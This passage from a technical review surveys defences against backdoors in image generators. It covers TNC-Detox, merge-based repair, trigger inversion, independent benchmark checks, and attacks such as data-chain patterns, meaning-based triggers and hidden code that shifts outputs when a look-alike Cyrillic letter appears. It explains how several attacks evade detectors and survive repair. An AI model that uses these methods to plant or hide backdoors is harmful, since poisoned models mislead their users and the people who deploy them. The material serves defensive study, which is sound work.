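One picture from the reference model would be too little to train on, because the backdoored model might memorise it. TNC-Detox therefore first expands the flagged prompt into 100 variants. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, adds objects, scenery or events before or after the original prompt but must leave the original words unchanged. "A beautiful dog on a beach" might become "a beautiful dog on a beach, with fishing boats in the distance". Every variant still contains the trigger, whatever it is.

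Keeping the whole prompt also preserves the words around the trigger. That should help against attacks like Hydra, whose triggers work only next to a particular concept, and against backdoors triggered by an idea rather than a fixed phrase. When the trigger is an idea, self-distillation has no clean prompt to use, but a reference model doesn't need one. Nobody has tested TNC-Detox on either kind of backdoor.

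Both models then generate an image for each variant. The reference model's image shows what should have appeared, while the backdoored model's usually shows the attacker's target. The defender needs only the finished images from the reference model, not its weights, so a hosted service would work.

Let $x^r_t$ and $x^p_t$ be noisy versions of the reference picture and the backdoored picture, made with the same noise $\epsilon$, and let $c$ be the suspicious prompt. The loss is

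$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x^r_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2 + \lambda\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(x^r_t,t,c),\,\epsilon_\theta(x^p_t,t,c)\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. The first term is the same as in finetune reversal, except that a generated picture takes the place of the original one.

The second term lowers the cosine between the two noise predictions. A network that denoised both pictures correctly would return $\epsilon$ for each, giving a cosine of 1. Lowering the cosine therefore makes the network worse at denoising the attacker's picture when the prompt contains the trigger. Since generation is repeated denoising, the network then has trouble completing that picture. In the earliest steps, though, both inputs are almost entirely the same noise, so the network can hardly predict the noise correctly for one and incorrectly for the other. Wang, Gu and colleagues expected this term to reduce quality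 somewhat.

To limit the damage, they train only at the abnormal steps, from the start of generation to the last step at which the flagged prompt crossed its threshold. In the experiments, they used the first 20 per cent of steps for patch backdoors and the first 60 per cent for object swaps. A defender wouldn't know the type of attack and would have to rely on the range the detector found for one prompt, which may be less accurate.

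Training takes 50 updates with two examples each, so it uses each variant about once. The repair took about three minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Results on four backdoors

The main comparison covers four backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4: two BadT2I patch backdoors, EvilEdit's zebra backdoor, and one planted with DreamBooth that turns dogs into toy dogs. The competing repairs are the two weight edits, UCE in the cross-attention layers and ReFACT in the text encoder. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the FID on ordinary prompts.

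| Backdoor | No repair | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox, first term only | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% / 39.3 | 0.5% / 39.4 | 0.8% / 128.5 | 43.9% / 44.2 | 0% / 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% / 41.2 | 74.5% / 41.2 | 0.1% / 46.7 | 54.4% / 43.8 | 0% / 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% / 36.3 | 37.3% / 36.8 | 0.6% / 112.4 | 18.7% / 40.7 | 4% / 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% / 54.8 | 81.7% / 54.8 | 91.4% / 73.3 | 39.6% / 39.4 | 2% / 35.1 |
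| Average | 84.9% / 42.9 | 48.5% / 43.0 | 23.2% / 90.2 | 39.2% / 42.0 | 1.5% / 42.4 |

TNC-Detox is the only repair that worked on all four backdoors, which helps a defender who doesn't know what kind the model has. If the kind is known, an edit may be better. ReFACT almost completely removed the one-character trigger without affecting ordinary prompts, while TNC-Detox raised the FID on those prompts by about four points. On the sentence trigger, UCE did about as well as TNC-Detox.

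The advantage is clearest for the object swaps. A second FID score compares the pictures from triggered prompts with those the clean model generates for the same prompts. For EvilEdit, this score was 134.5 before repair, 116.1 after UCE and 60.1 after TNC-Detox. UCE removed the zebra but didn't bring back the dog. The reference model supplies pictures of dogs, so the network can learn what the trigger phrase should mean.

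TNC-Detox appears to do some harm on ordinary prompts. For the first three backdoors, the average FID on these prompts rose from 38.9 before the repair to 44.8 after it. The average across all the backdoors fell from 42.9 to 42.4 only because of a large drop for DreamBooth. Some damage was likely, because every training example contains the trigger. In the two-weight model, training on such examples alone corrected the output for the triggered prompt but worsened it for the ordinary one. An easy precaution would be to add some ordinary prompts, with the pictures the model produced before the repair as the reference.

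The FID scores also favour TNC-Detox because they measure how closely the repaired model's pictures resemble those of a clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, which also supplied the training pictures. A repair that makes the model imitate v1.4 more closely will score well even if the model loses something that v1.4 doesn't have.

A separate test checked whether the repair preserved artistic styles. Before the repair, a model with the one-character backdoor produced a recognisable Van Gogh style in 94 per cent of the pictures that called for it, a Picasso style in 82 per cent and the style of Japanese ukiyo-e prints in 64 per cent. Repair with TNC-Detox lowered these shares only slightly. The original Stable Diffusion can already produce all three styles, so the result doesn't show whether the repair would preserve a style that somebody added later.

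### How much the second term and the step range contribute

Without the second term, the attack still succeeded 39.2 per cent of the time on average. With both terms but training at all steps, it succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time. The second term and the restriction on training steps both seem to help, but 50 updates are very few. Finetune reversal removed a patch almost completely with the first term alone, though it trained for 200 epochs. Longer training on the reference pictures might therefore work as well without the second term.

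The same applies to the range of steps. If the abnormal steps are the first fifth, only about 10 of 50 updates spread evenly over all steps fall where they are needed. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that training at all steps needed about 200 updates to suppress the backdoor as well as TNC-Detox did, which puts about 40 in that range. Concentrating the updates may therefore account for most of the improvement. They also found that the longer training did more damage to the model, so the narrower range is still worthwhile. A defender whose detector fails to find the range can train at all steps and accept the extra damage.

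Two further tests indicate that the repair is fairly robust. The attack success rate was zero with 10 to 200 variants of the prompt, although more variants gave better pictures. After repairing the one-character backdoor, Wang, Gu and colleagues put up to five copies of the trigger into a prompt, and the patch appeared in at most 0.1 per cent of the pictures. Both tests cover only the trigger in the flagged prompt. If the attacker planted several triggers, the variants would contain only that one, and the others might still work.

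### Using the reference model instead

In the main experiment, the reference model was the unattacked version of the model the attacker had modified. A defender who can get that version could use it in place of the backdoored model, and would then be certain the backdoor was gone without needing a detector or any training.

A service provider that has finetuned the model for its own purposes would lose this work by switching. An and colleagues gave the loss of useful abilities as their reason for repairing a model at all. The reason is good in principle, but the experiments by Wang, Gu and colleagues don't test it, because their backdoored models had no valuable finetuning to preserve, apart from what the attacker had added. The drop in FID for the DreamBooth model even suggests that the repair could undo a provider's finetuning. The repair brought that model's ordinary pictures closer to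 those of the original Stable Diffusion, which is an improvement if the attack caused the difference but a loss if the provider's own training did.

Suppose a furniture company has finetuned its model to draw its own chairs, and a flagged prompt names one of them. The reference model wasn't trained on that chair, so it draws a different one, and TNC-Detox then trains the company's model to draw the wrong chair in 100 different settings. The repair works best when both models can draw what the flagged prompt describes, but the reference model can't draw the provider's own products. A fair test would finetune a model on something new, plant a backdoor, repair the model, and then check whether the backdoor is gone and the new ability remains.

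Wang, Gu and colleagues also tested the repair on a different architecture. They backdoored SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, and repaired it with pictures from v1.4.

| Backdoor in SDXL | ASR before | ASR after | FID on ordinary prompts, before | FID on ordinary prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% | 0% | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% | 0% | 63.6 | 65.2 |
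| EvilEdit | 65.1% | 5.5% | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| DreamBooth | 98.6% | 2.5% | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Using a different model as the reference partly answers the objection that a defender could just switch to the clean original. The reference doesn't have to share the backdoored model's weights or architecture, and it can even be the weaker model. The method could therefore repair a model whose original version is no longer available, as long as some other model can draw the same subjects. The objection still applies to SDXL, because a defender could download the official version.

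Training a better model on a weaker model's pictures may also make it draw more like the weaker one. This wouldn't be visible in the FID scores, because they are measured against v1.4 too. The high scores before the repair probably reflect the ordinary difference between the two models more than any harm from the backdoor. A comparison with pictures from an unattacked SDXL would have been more informative.

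Replacing the model is therefore better whenever the defender can identify the original and doesn't need the changes made to it since. TNC-Detox makes most sense when the model has valuable finetuning in its main weights, nobody has located the trigger, and the suspicious prompt is about an ordinary subject. If somebody has located the trigger, self-distillation is likely to preserve more, because the model's own pictures reflect everything it has learned.

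### When the reference model is wrong too

The reference model may have the same backdoor. Two community models can be derived from the same backdoored model, and a trigger that works in one may work in the other. Even models with separate origins may have learned from the same poisoned images. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a way for artists to alter their pictures so that a generator trained on them learns, for example, to draw cats when the prompt asks for dogs. Pictures altered using one model also corrupted models with other architectures, with success rates between 72 and 90 per cent. Nightshade has no hidden trigger, but it shows that models with different architectures can learn the same mistake from the same poisoned images.

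A reference model with a different backdoor is less of a worry, since the variants of one prompt are unlikely to contain its trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this for artificial triggers, but not for triggers based on patterns that occur naturally in clean images. In its experiments with image classifiers, backdoors with artificial triggers almost never passed to a second model that learned from the first one's answers to clean images.

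One person can check a training set of 100 pictures in a few minutes, discarding any that contain the target or ignore the prompt. This should be enough when the target is a fixed image or a patch. An imposed style or a subtle object swap is harder to recognise, but comparing pictures from two unrelated reference models would help.

### Merging several models

If the other model has the same architecture, the defender can use its weights as well as its pictures. Hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights, usually to combine two styles, and this can also weaken a backdoor. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor as the difference $\delta$ between the weights of a backdoored model and those of the same model finetuned without the attack. Suppose two models started from the same weights $\theta_0$, one with the useful update $u_1$ and a backdoor, the other with the useful update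 $u_2$. Their average is

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac12(u_1+\delta) + \tfrac12u_2$$

This merge halves the backdoor's strength, which may leave it too weak to produce the target. It also halves the useful updates, but any merge weakens them.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, measured how often averaging is enough to remove a backdoor. They trained small diffusion models that take no prompts on CIFAR-10 or on the CelebA-HQ collection of faces, and merged them in pairs with equal weights. In some pairs one model had a backdoor, and in others both did, with different targets. Plain averaging reduced the attack success rate to zero in 10 of 14 pairs and to 0.2 per cent in another. The other three pairs, with rates from 48 to 100 per cent, all involved BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging.

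How the models are combined matters. MaxFusion runs both models and blends their predictions instead of averaging their weights. When both CIFAR-10 models had a backdoor, one of the backdoor targets still worked at least 93 per cent of the time after MaxFusion for all four attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DiffSafeMerge, tries to remove what averaging leaves behind. The defender doesn't know which model has a backdoor, or whether any does, but has a trusted copy of the common starting point $\theta_0$ and a few clean images (eight for CIFAR-10 and four for the faces). The method divides the network into blocks of layers and works in four stages:

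1. It removes one model's contribution to one block of the merged network and records how much the noise predictions change, first on ordinary noisy images and then on images with a generic disturbance such as a patch or a texture.
2. It gives the block a high risk score if its contribution has a much larger effect on the disturbed images and if that effect points in the same direction when the models are mixed in other proportions. It lowers the score if removing the contribution makes the network worse at denoising clean images.
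3. It shrinks each risky contribution and fills the gap with the trusted starting weights, not with more of the other model, which might have a backdoor too.
4. It tries several strengths of shrinking and keeps the strongest one that raises the denoising error on the clean images by no more than 2 per cent.

If $\alpha_i$ is the planned share of model $i$, $a_{i,g}$ its risk score in block $g$ (between 0 and 1) and $\eta$ the strength, the new share is

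$$c_{i,g} = \alpha_i(1-\eta\,a_{i,g})$$

At full strength, a model with a planned share of 0.5 and a score of 0.8 has its share reduced to 0.1. If the other model keeps its 0.5, the trusted weights supply the remaining 0.4. The total reduction in any block can't exceed 0.85, so even if both models get the highest score, each keeps a share of 0.075.

The generic disturbances stand in for the unknown trigger, on the assumption that a block with a backdoor will also overreact to other unusual patterns. Unlike the inversion methods, this approach doesn't require the defender to reconstruct the attacker's pattern.

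### What the trusted weights contribute

DiffSafeMerge produced no target image in any of the 14 pairs, with 3,072 triggered samples per target for CIFAR-10 and 768 for the faces. The backdoor's true success rate is therefore probably below about 0.13 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 per cent for the faces. DiffSafeMerge also worked against an attacker who trained the backdoor to receive a low risk score. The calculation averaged 16 minutes of GPU time per pair.

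DiffSafeMerge's effect on ordinary pictures varied. Its clearest success was on the faces with BadMerging in both models, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from 48 per cent under plain averaging to zero and barely changed the FID, from 141.4 to 141.7. For the faces with VillanDiffusion in one model, averaging alone had already stopped the backdoor, and DiffSafeMerge raised the FID from 248.4 to 339.8. Ordinary finetuning of the averaged model on clean images also gave a success rate of zero for that pair, with an FID of 81.8.

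In the two CIFAR-10 pairs where the backdoor survived averaging best, the averaged model had an FID of about 430 on ordinary pictures. Nobody would deploy such a model, so the backdoor was less of a hidden danger than its 100 per cent success rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at one of these pairs, with BadMerging in both models, which they had also used to tune the method.

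| Treatment | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 435.4 |
| DiffSafeMerge | 0% | 57.1 |
| Shrinking every contribution by the same factor | 0% | 51.7 |
| Shrinking randomly chosen blocks, three attempts | 0% | 56.0 to 94.6 |
| Trusted starting weights alone | 0% | 52.4 |
| DiffSafeMerge with 16 clean images instead of 8 | 100% | 130.9 |

Shrinking everything equally worked slightly better than using the elaborate risk scores, so most of the benefit in this case came from returning to the trusted weights. The failure with 16 images is more troubling, because a defender would expect more clean images to help and, without the trigger, could not tell that the backdoor had survived.

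The trusted weights alone also scored well, which again raises the question of why one wouldn't simply use them instead of repairing the backdoored model. Zhang and colleagues point out that doing so would discard everything the merged models had learned since. But all the CIFAR-10 models generate the same kind of picture, and FID doesn't measure any ability that only one of them has. As with TNC-Detox, the experiments show that a related clean model can help remove a backdoor, but not how much of the backdoored model's later learning survives.

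DiffSafeMerge also doesn't cover text-to-image models, whose users more often combine LoRA modules than whole networks. Inspecting each module separately wouldn't be enough, because *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates pairs of modules that behave normally alone but produce the attacker's target when a user loads both.

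## Whether the repairs hold in independent tests, against new attacks and on newer models

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own repairs, usually on early versions of Stable Diffusion and against attacks they chose. Relying on these results means assuming that other people would get similar ones and that the repairs work on the model at hand. Many repairs also assume that the backdoored model's ordinary pictures are clean, or that the trigger is a short piece of text that a defender can delete. Each of these assumptions is sometimes wrong, and different repairs fail depending on which one is.

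### Repeating the tests

*BackdoorDM* runs nine attacks and four defences in one software framework. It is a useful check because its developers have no defence of their own to promote. They tested Elijah, which reconstructs a noise trigger and trains the model to ignore it, on small models trained on CIFAR-10. The target image was always a cartoon cat, and they measured the mean squared error between it and the triggered output. A successful repair should raise this error.

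| Attack | Error before | Change in error | FID before | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | +0.34 | 18.2 | +0.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | +0.13 | 13.5 | +1.5 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | +0.04 | 19.7 | +11.7 |
| InviBackdoor (invisible trigger) | 0.095 | 0.00 | 58.2 | −39.3 |

Elijah clearly worked on BadDiffusion. After the repair, the error between the model's outputs and the attacker's target image, a cat, was 0.36. The researchers got the same value when they ran the unrepaired model with a sampler that largely disables this backdoor. For VillanDiffusion, which had the same target, the error was less than half that, at 0.16, so Elijah may only have weakened that backdoor.

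For TrojDiff, the error hardly changed and the FID rose by more than half. An and colleagues had reported an average fall of 99 per cent in the attack success rate for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion together, with an FID increase of only 3 per cent. There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- Elijah assumes that the network's noise estimate contains about half the trigger. Mo and colleagues had already argued that this is wrong for TrojDiff.
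- An and colleagues averaged over 296 backdoored models, while the benchmark gives one result per attack. An unlucky training run would affect it much more.
- The TrojDiff measurement may be unreliable. Its error before the repair was 0.07 whether the attacker had poisoned 10 or 90 per cent of the data, while BadDiffusion's error fell almost to zero as the share rose. A constant error like this could come from the way the software processes or compares the pictures.

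The result for the invisible trigger is the most worrying. Elijah left the backdoor as strong as before but improved the FID from 58.2 to 18.9, probably because its training on clean images undid the damage the attack had done to ordinary pictures. A defender who didn't know the real trigger would see better pictures and could easily conclude that the repair had worked. Three inversion methods also failed against imperceptible triggers in the later TooBad tests, missing every backdoor that used one.

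The benchmark did reproduce the results of TERD's check on incoming noise, which correctly classified all triggered and all clean noise for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The benchmark has no TERD result for the invisible trigger.

For text triggers, the researchers first tested a VillanDiffusion backdoor that makes the model draw the cat when the prompt contains "latte coffee". T2IShield, which finds the trigger in the prompt and edits out its effect, raised the error from 0.001 to 0.16, but it also did considerable damage to ordinary pictures, raising the FID from 28.8 to 64.6. Replacing the words of the prompt with synonyms did worse on both measures, raising the error by only 0.08 and the FID by 110.

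They then tested five backdoors that turn a dog into a cat. GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, which gave three scores: how often the cat appeared, how much of the rest of the prompt the picture still showed, and how well the model followed ordinary prompts. The second score would be useful in any test of a repair, because the attack success rate doesn't cover it. Before any defence, EvilEdit's triggered pictures kept 85 per cent of the other content, while Rickrolling's kept 5.5 per cent. Rickrolling's score was low because this version of the attack replaced the whole prompt with "A photo of a cat".

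After T2IShield, all three scores were exactly zero for all five backdoors. Taken literally, these scores mean that the repaired models no longer drew anything that any prompt asked for. That is hard to believe, since even pictures unrelated to their prompts would sometimes contain a person or a table by chance. It also conflicts with the tests by Wang, Gu and colleagues, in which ReFACT, one of the two edits used in T2IShield, barely changed the quality of ordinary pictures. A software fault or an error in the table is more likely. The benchmark's results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 may contain another error, because two quite different attacks have the same success rate and the same preservation score to the last decimal place. Until somebody repeats the dog-and-cat test, it gives little evidence about T2IShield.

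The benchmark tested only the version of the synonym defence that replaces words. Rickrolling's success rate rose from 96.8 to 100 per cent under this version, but its trigger is an unusual character, and another version that replaces look-alike characters should stop it. BadT2I's success rate rose from 40 to 83 per cent, which the researchers don't explain. The defence picks synonyms by the similarity of their word vectors, so it may sometimes have replaced "dog" with "cat", which is the attacker's target.

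Repair by trigger inversion therefore has good independent support for BadDiffusion, partial support for VillanDiffusion and little for TrojDiff or invisible triggers. The case for prompt-based editing is weaker than the original results suggested, but the benchmark isn't conclusive. The four defences it covers do not include SKD-CAG, Diff-Cleanse or TNC-Detox.

### When the ordinary pictures are poisoned

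Self-distillation, Elijah, Diff-Cleanse and several detectors all rely on the backdoored model's untriggered output. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes generators whose untriggered output can't be trusted, because they add a faint pattern to pictures of one class, such as golf balls, even when the prompt is ordinary. The pictures still show golf balls, but an image classifier trained on them learns to label anything that carries the pattern as a golf ball.

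When the generator was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers mislabelled 99.6 per cent of images carrying the most effective pattern, and between 63 and 80 per cent of those carrying four other patterns. With a finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, the rates were 64 and 47 per cent for the two patterns tested. Ordinary quality checks would not have caught this, because the CIFAR-10 generators had FID scores between 9.0 and 9.5, compared with 9.0 for a clean one, and the classifiers were 94 per cent accurate on normal images.

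The definition of a backdoor allows a small difference $\delta$ on ordinary prompts, and a faint pattern can stay within that limit while still doing all the harm the attacker wants. A small $\delta$ is therefore good evidence that a model generates images normally, but not that those images are safe to train on.

Self-distillation can't repair such a model. There is no trigger to delete from the prompt, so the teacher and the student receive the same input and produce the same output, which leaves no difference to train on. If a defender used the model's own images to preserve quality while removing a different backdoor, the training would also reinforce the pattern.

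Clean finetuning often fails against hidden triggers, but it looks much more promising here. The words "golf ball" are enough to produce the pattern, so any captioned photograph of a golf ball gives the model a correct example. In the two-weight model, ordinary examples now have an error to correct. Lu and colleagues didn't try to repair the generators, but they found that when half the golf-ball-type images in the CIFAR-10 training set were clean, the success rate fell from 99.6 to 76 per cent for the most effective pattern and from 72 to 14 per cent for another. Clean images added after the attack might have less effect.

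A reference model could also supply clean pictures, but the defender would first have to know which class to correct. To find out, the defender could average many pictures of each class and compare the result with an average from an unrelated model. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies between pictures by about 60 levels out of 255 and the backdoor's pattern changes it by 10. The average of 400 pictures varies by only $60/\sqrt{400} = 3$ levels, so a fixed pattern would begin to show. This wouldn't work for a pattern that changes from picture to picture, and the two models might differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

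Lu and colleagues tested existing defences only on the classifiers. Pruning neurons that clean images rarely activate never removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy, and a standard search for hidden triggers did not flag the classifiers.

### Rules that clean data already contains

A trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally in clean data, though the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, not generators. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a student classifier trained on a backdoored classifier's outputs for clean images learned almost no response to artificial triggers. Their attack, DAR, instead uses a visual feature that a few per cent of clean images already have.

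| Trigger | Success rate in the backdoored classifier | Success rate in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Added patch | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Added reflection | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Warped image | 100% | 0.1% |
| Blended image | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| DAR, feature in one corner | 100% | 96.2% |
| DAR, feature of the whole image | 100% | 96.7% |

With a smaller pair of networks, DAR's success rates in the student were 94.8 and 99.0 per cent. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so if a feature appears in 3 per cent of them, the student trains on roughly 38,000 examples of the attacker's rule in each pass through the data, without anyone needing to add a trigger.

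Whether the rule passes to the student depends on the choice of images. DAR's success rate was at least 94.7 per cent when Lee and colleagues used 50 ImageNet classes that included the attacker's target class, and zero when they used 50 classes without it. But a defender who doesn't know the target can't tell which class to leave out, and a student trained without a class may not learn to recognise it.

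After finetuning on a small set of clean images, the whole-image version of the backdoor still succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time in the larger network. In the smaller network, its success rate fell to 3 per cent, but the classifier's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 68 to 55 per cent. A pruning method that uses no data completely removed the corner version from both networks but had almost no effect on the whole-image version.

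If image generators behave in the same way, copying a model's responses to ordinary prompts would remove a trigger such as an invisible character but not one such as "beautiful dog", which ordinary users also type. A distilled version of a suspicious generator might therefore be no safer than the original. TNC-Detox could have the same problem, because a reference model that learned from the backdoored model's pictures could have inherited the backdoor. SKD-CAG is less exposed if the defender knows the trigger, because it trains on prompts that contain it.

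### Triggers defined by meaning

Concept editing, self-distillation and most trigger searches assume that the trigger consists of particular words or characters. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presents SemBD, whose trigger is a combination of a subject, an action, an object and a scene. Prompts that describe the whole combination activate the backdoor even when they are worded differently, while prompts that describe only part of it should work normally. The attack succeeded every time in the paper's tests and largely survived clean finetuning.

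Paraphrases can share a trigger because the text encoder gives them similar vectors. Suppose $c$ and $c'$ are the encodings of two prompts and $W$ is the matrix that turns them into keys or values for cross-attention. Then

$$\lVert Wc - Wc'\rVert \le \lVert W\rVert\,\lVert c-c'\rVert$$

If the encodings are close, the keys and values must be fairly close too. The trigger is in effect a region around one meaning, so a list of forbidden phrases can't cover every wording in it.

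The SemBD paper reports detection rates as low as 2 to 25.8 per cent for T2IShield, NaviT2I and UFID against its backdoor attack. UFID makes small changes to a prompt and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously similar. T2IShield relies on the attention maps all taking on one shape, which they don't under SemBD because its targets contain several objects.

Spreading the trigger over several words can also hide it from NaviT2I, whose score divides the effect of the most influential word by the average effect of the words outside the top quarter. In a hypothetical eight-word prompt where a one-word trigger has an effect of 3 and every other word has an effect of 1, the score is 3. If the trigger instead requires four words, each with an effect of 3, the average rises to 1.67 and the score falls to 1.8. T2IShield's method of halving the prompt has a similar problem, because the trigger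 may be split between the two halves.

Editing one wording out of the cross-attention weights would also affect its paraphrases, but it would affect similar harmless prompts too. In the earlier numerical example for UCE, the trigger moved 91 per cent of the way to an empty prompt. A paraphrase whose overlap with the trigger is 0.9 would move 82 per cent of the way. A harmless prompt with three of the trigger's four elements might have an overlap of 0.8, and it would move 73 per cent of the way. The defender would have to list many such harmless prompts as ones to preserve. SemBD keeps partial descriptions working normally, so the weights can evidently encode this distinction, but a defender would first have to find out where the boundary lies.

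When the trigger is an idea, self-distillation has no clean prompt to use. The correct pictures would have to come from a reference model or from the original images, and their captions would have to express the idea in several ways.

SemBD changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, so a defender could remove the attacker's changes by copying these matrices from the official version of the model. This would work regardless of the trigger's meaning. But the defender would need to know which official version the attacker started from, and the model would lose any useful finetuning in those matrices.

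### Stable Diffusion 3

The repairs also have to work on newer image generators, which differ from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in ways that matter. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 don't predict the noise in a picture. They predict a velocity, the direction from the clean picture to the noise. If $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, where $t$ now runs from 0 to 1, the velocity is $v = \epsilon - x_0$, and

$$x_0 = x_t - tv, \qquad \epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$$

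A velocity prediction therefore contains the same information as a noise prediction, so SKD-CAG could work the same way by comparing two velocities instead of two noise estimates. Its attention loss and UCE's weight edits are harder to transfer, because the newer models process text and image tokens together and have no separate cross-attention layers. These models also use more than one text encoder, so repairing only one may not be enough.

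Wang, Gu and colleagues tested two detectors on four versions of Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they had to adapt TNC-Detect to measure changes in the latent between steps instead of changes in the noise prediction. They tested only the two BadT2I backdoors on that model, so the fairest comparison between versions is the average accuracy on those two.

| Model | TNC-Detect | NaviT2I |
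|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 92.5% | 83.0% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 93.0% | 81.3% |
| SDXL | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 81.1% | 51.2% |

NaviT2I performed close to chance on Stable Diffusion 3, although it had worked about as well on SDXL as on the older versions. This suggests that the change in architecture matters more than model size. TNC-Detect still worked on Stable Diffusion 3, but it misclassified almost one prompt in five. Wang, Gu and colleagues had tested TNC-Detect against adaptive attacks, but not on this model, so those results may not hold there. They tested repairs only on v1.4 and SDXL. TNC-Detox relies on the detector to find the abnormal steps, and a less accurate detector might choose the wrong ones.

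Newer models can also be harder to attack. In *BackdoorDM*, the success rate of BadT2I's object swap fell from 40 per cent on Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 8 per cent on v2.0, and that of a DreamBooth backdoor fell from 51 to 4 per cent. The researchers suggest that v2.0 is more robust because it was trained on more varied data. However, the success rates of the two style backdoors fell by less than two percentage points, and an attacker could tune the attacks that did worse on v2.0 to suit that model.

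### Models that build pictures from tokens

Some recent systems, called unified autoregressive models, generate both text and images as a sequence of tokens, each depending on those before it, rather than by removing noise. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two such models, LIQUID and Janus-Pro. A common word in the prompt made the model put a logo or symbol in the picture and then promote it in the accompanying text.

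Poisoning 1 per cent of the finetuning data was enough to implant the backdoor. When the prompt included the trigger word, the picture and the text both contained the attacker's content in 28 to 57 per cent of LIQUID's outputs, depending on the target, and in 20 to 90 per cent of Janus-Pro's. Without the trigger word, neither model produced the target in these tests.

None of the noise-based methods apply to these models, which have no starting noise for Elijah, TERD or Diff-Cleanse to search for a trigger and no denoising steps for TNC-Detect to compare. Braun and colleagues say that existing defences don't transfer directly.

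Self-distillation could in principle be adapted, because a defender can compare the two models' probabilities for each next token. If $p_{\theta'}$ is the frozen backdoored model, $p_{\theta''}$ the copy under repair and $v_{<j}$ the image tokens before position $j$, the loss would be

$$\sum_j D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s, v_{<j})\,\Vert\,p_{\theta''}(\cdot \mid s\oplus\rho, v_{<j})\big)$$

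Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $s$ is the clean prompt and $\rho$ is the trigger. Wang, Lin and colleagues also repaired text models that fill in masked words, which suggests that this kind of repair doesn't depend on image noise. But the loss above corrects only the picture. These backdoors can also make the model produce the attacker's text when a user uploads a picture of the target, and this could still happen after the repair. Preventing it would need a second loss for the text that follows an image.

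Checking only the pictures would also underestimate the problem. In one LIQUID test, a classifier found the target symbol in 59 per cent of the pictures, but the attacker's text appeared 95 per cent of the time. Braun and colleagues suggest that traces of the symbol too faint for the classifier to detect may be enough to trigger the text.

One defence is for developers who unknowingly train on poisoned data. It uses each image–text pair in both directions, so the model sometimes generates the image from the text and sometimes describes the image. This gives the model conflicting lessons about the poisoned pictures. In LIQUID, the share of outputs with both the symbol and the text fell from 57.2 to 2.4 per cent in one case, from 48.4 to zero in another and from 28.3 to 7.8 per cent in the third. FID rose by about one to one and a half points. The defence breaks the link between the picture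 and the text, but a backdoor that affects only one of them can survive. It also requires control of the original training, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

### Backdoors in the model's code

All the repairs that change weights assume that the backdoor is in the weights. A downloaded model can also include program code that defines its architecture, and the user's computer runs this code when it loads the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) hides a rule in that code. When the prompt contains a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, the code shifts the text encoder's output towards content such as nudity or violence. Pictures from prompts without the letter stay the same.

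They used harmless COCO captions to test three image generators and had another model judge whether each picture contained the unwanted content.

| Model | Nudity with the trigger | Violence with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| FLUX.1 | 90.5% | 91.4% |

Without the trigger, every rate was below 1 per cent. The two newer models were affected much more, perhaps because they use an additional, more capable text encoder.

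Briglia and colleagues point out that ordinary finetuning can't change the part of the code that recognises the trigger, because it has no trainable weights. The closest equivalent in the two-weight model is to fix $b$ at 5. Training on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples can then do no better than $a = -1.5$, which gives −1.5 for ordinary prompts and 3.5 for triggered prompts, when both should give 1. The later layers of a real network could learn to cancel the shift, so finetune reversal or self-distillation might still suppress the target. But the hidden rule would remain in the code, and later training might expose it again.

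Reading the code is not a reliable alternative. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models that interpret images, and asked which version they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version for one model and ten for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in one of the models. With only 14 people, the true detection rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third, and five minutes is short for a security review. But the reviewers already had the right files, which a real defender might not.

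An automatic detector did better. It measures how much a model's internal representation changes from one layer to the next and learns the normal pattern from clean inputs. In one model, it caught 92 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean ones. In the other, it caught all triggered inputs, wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of clean ones and identified the trigger word 99.8 per cent of the time. Both models interpret or retrieve images, so the results don't show how well the detector would work on an image generator.

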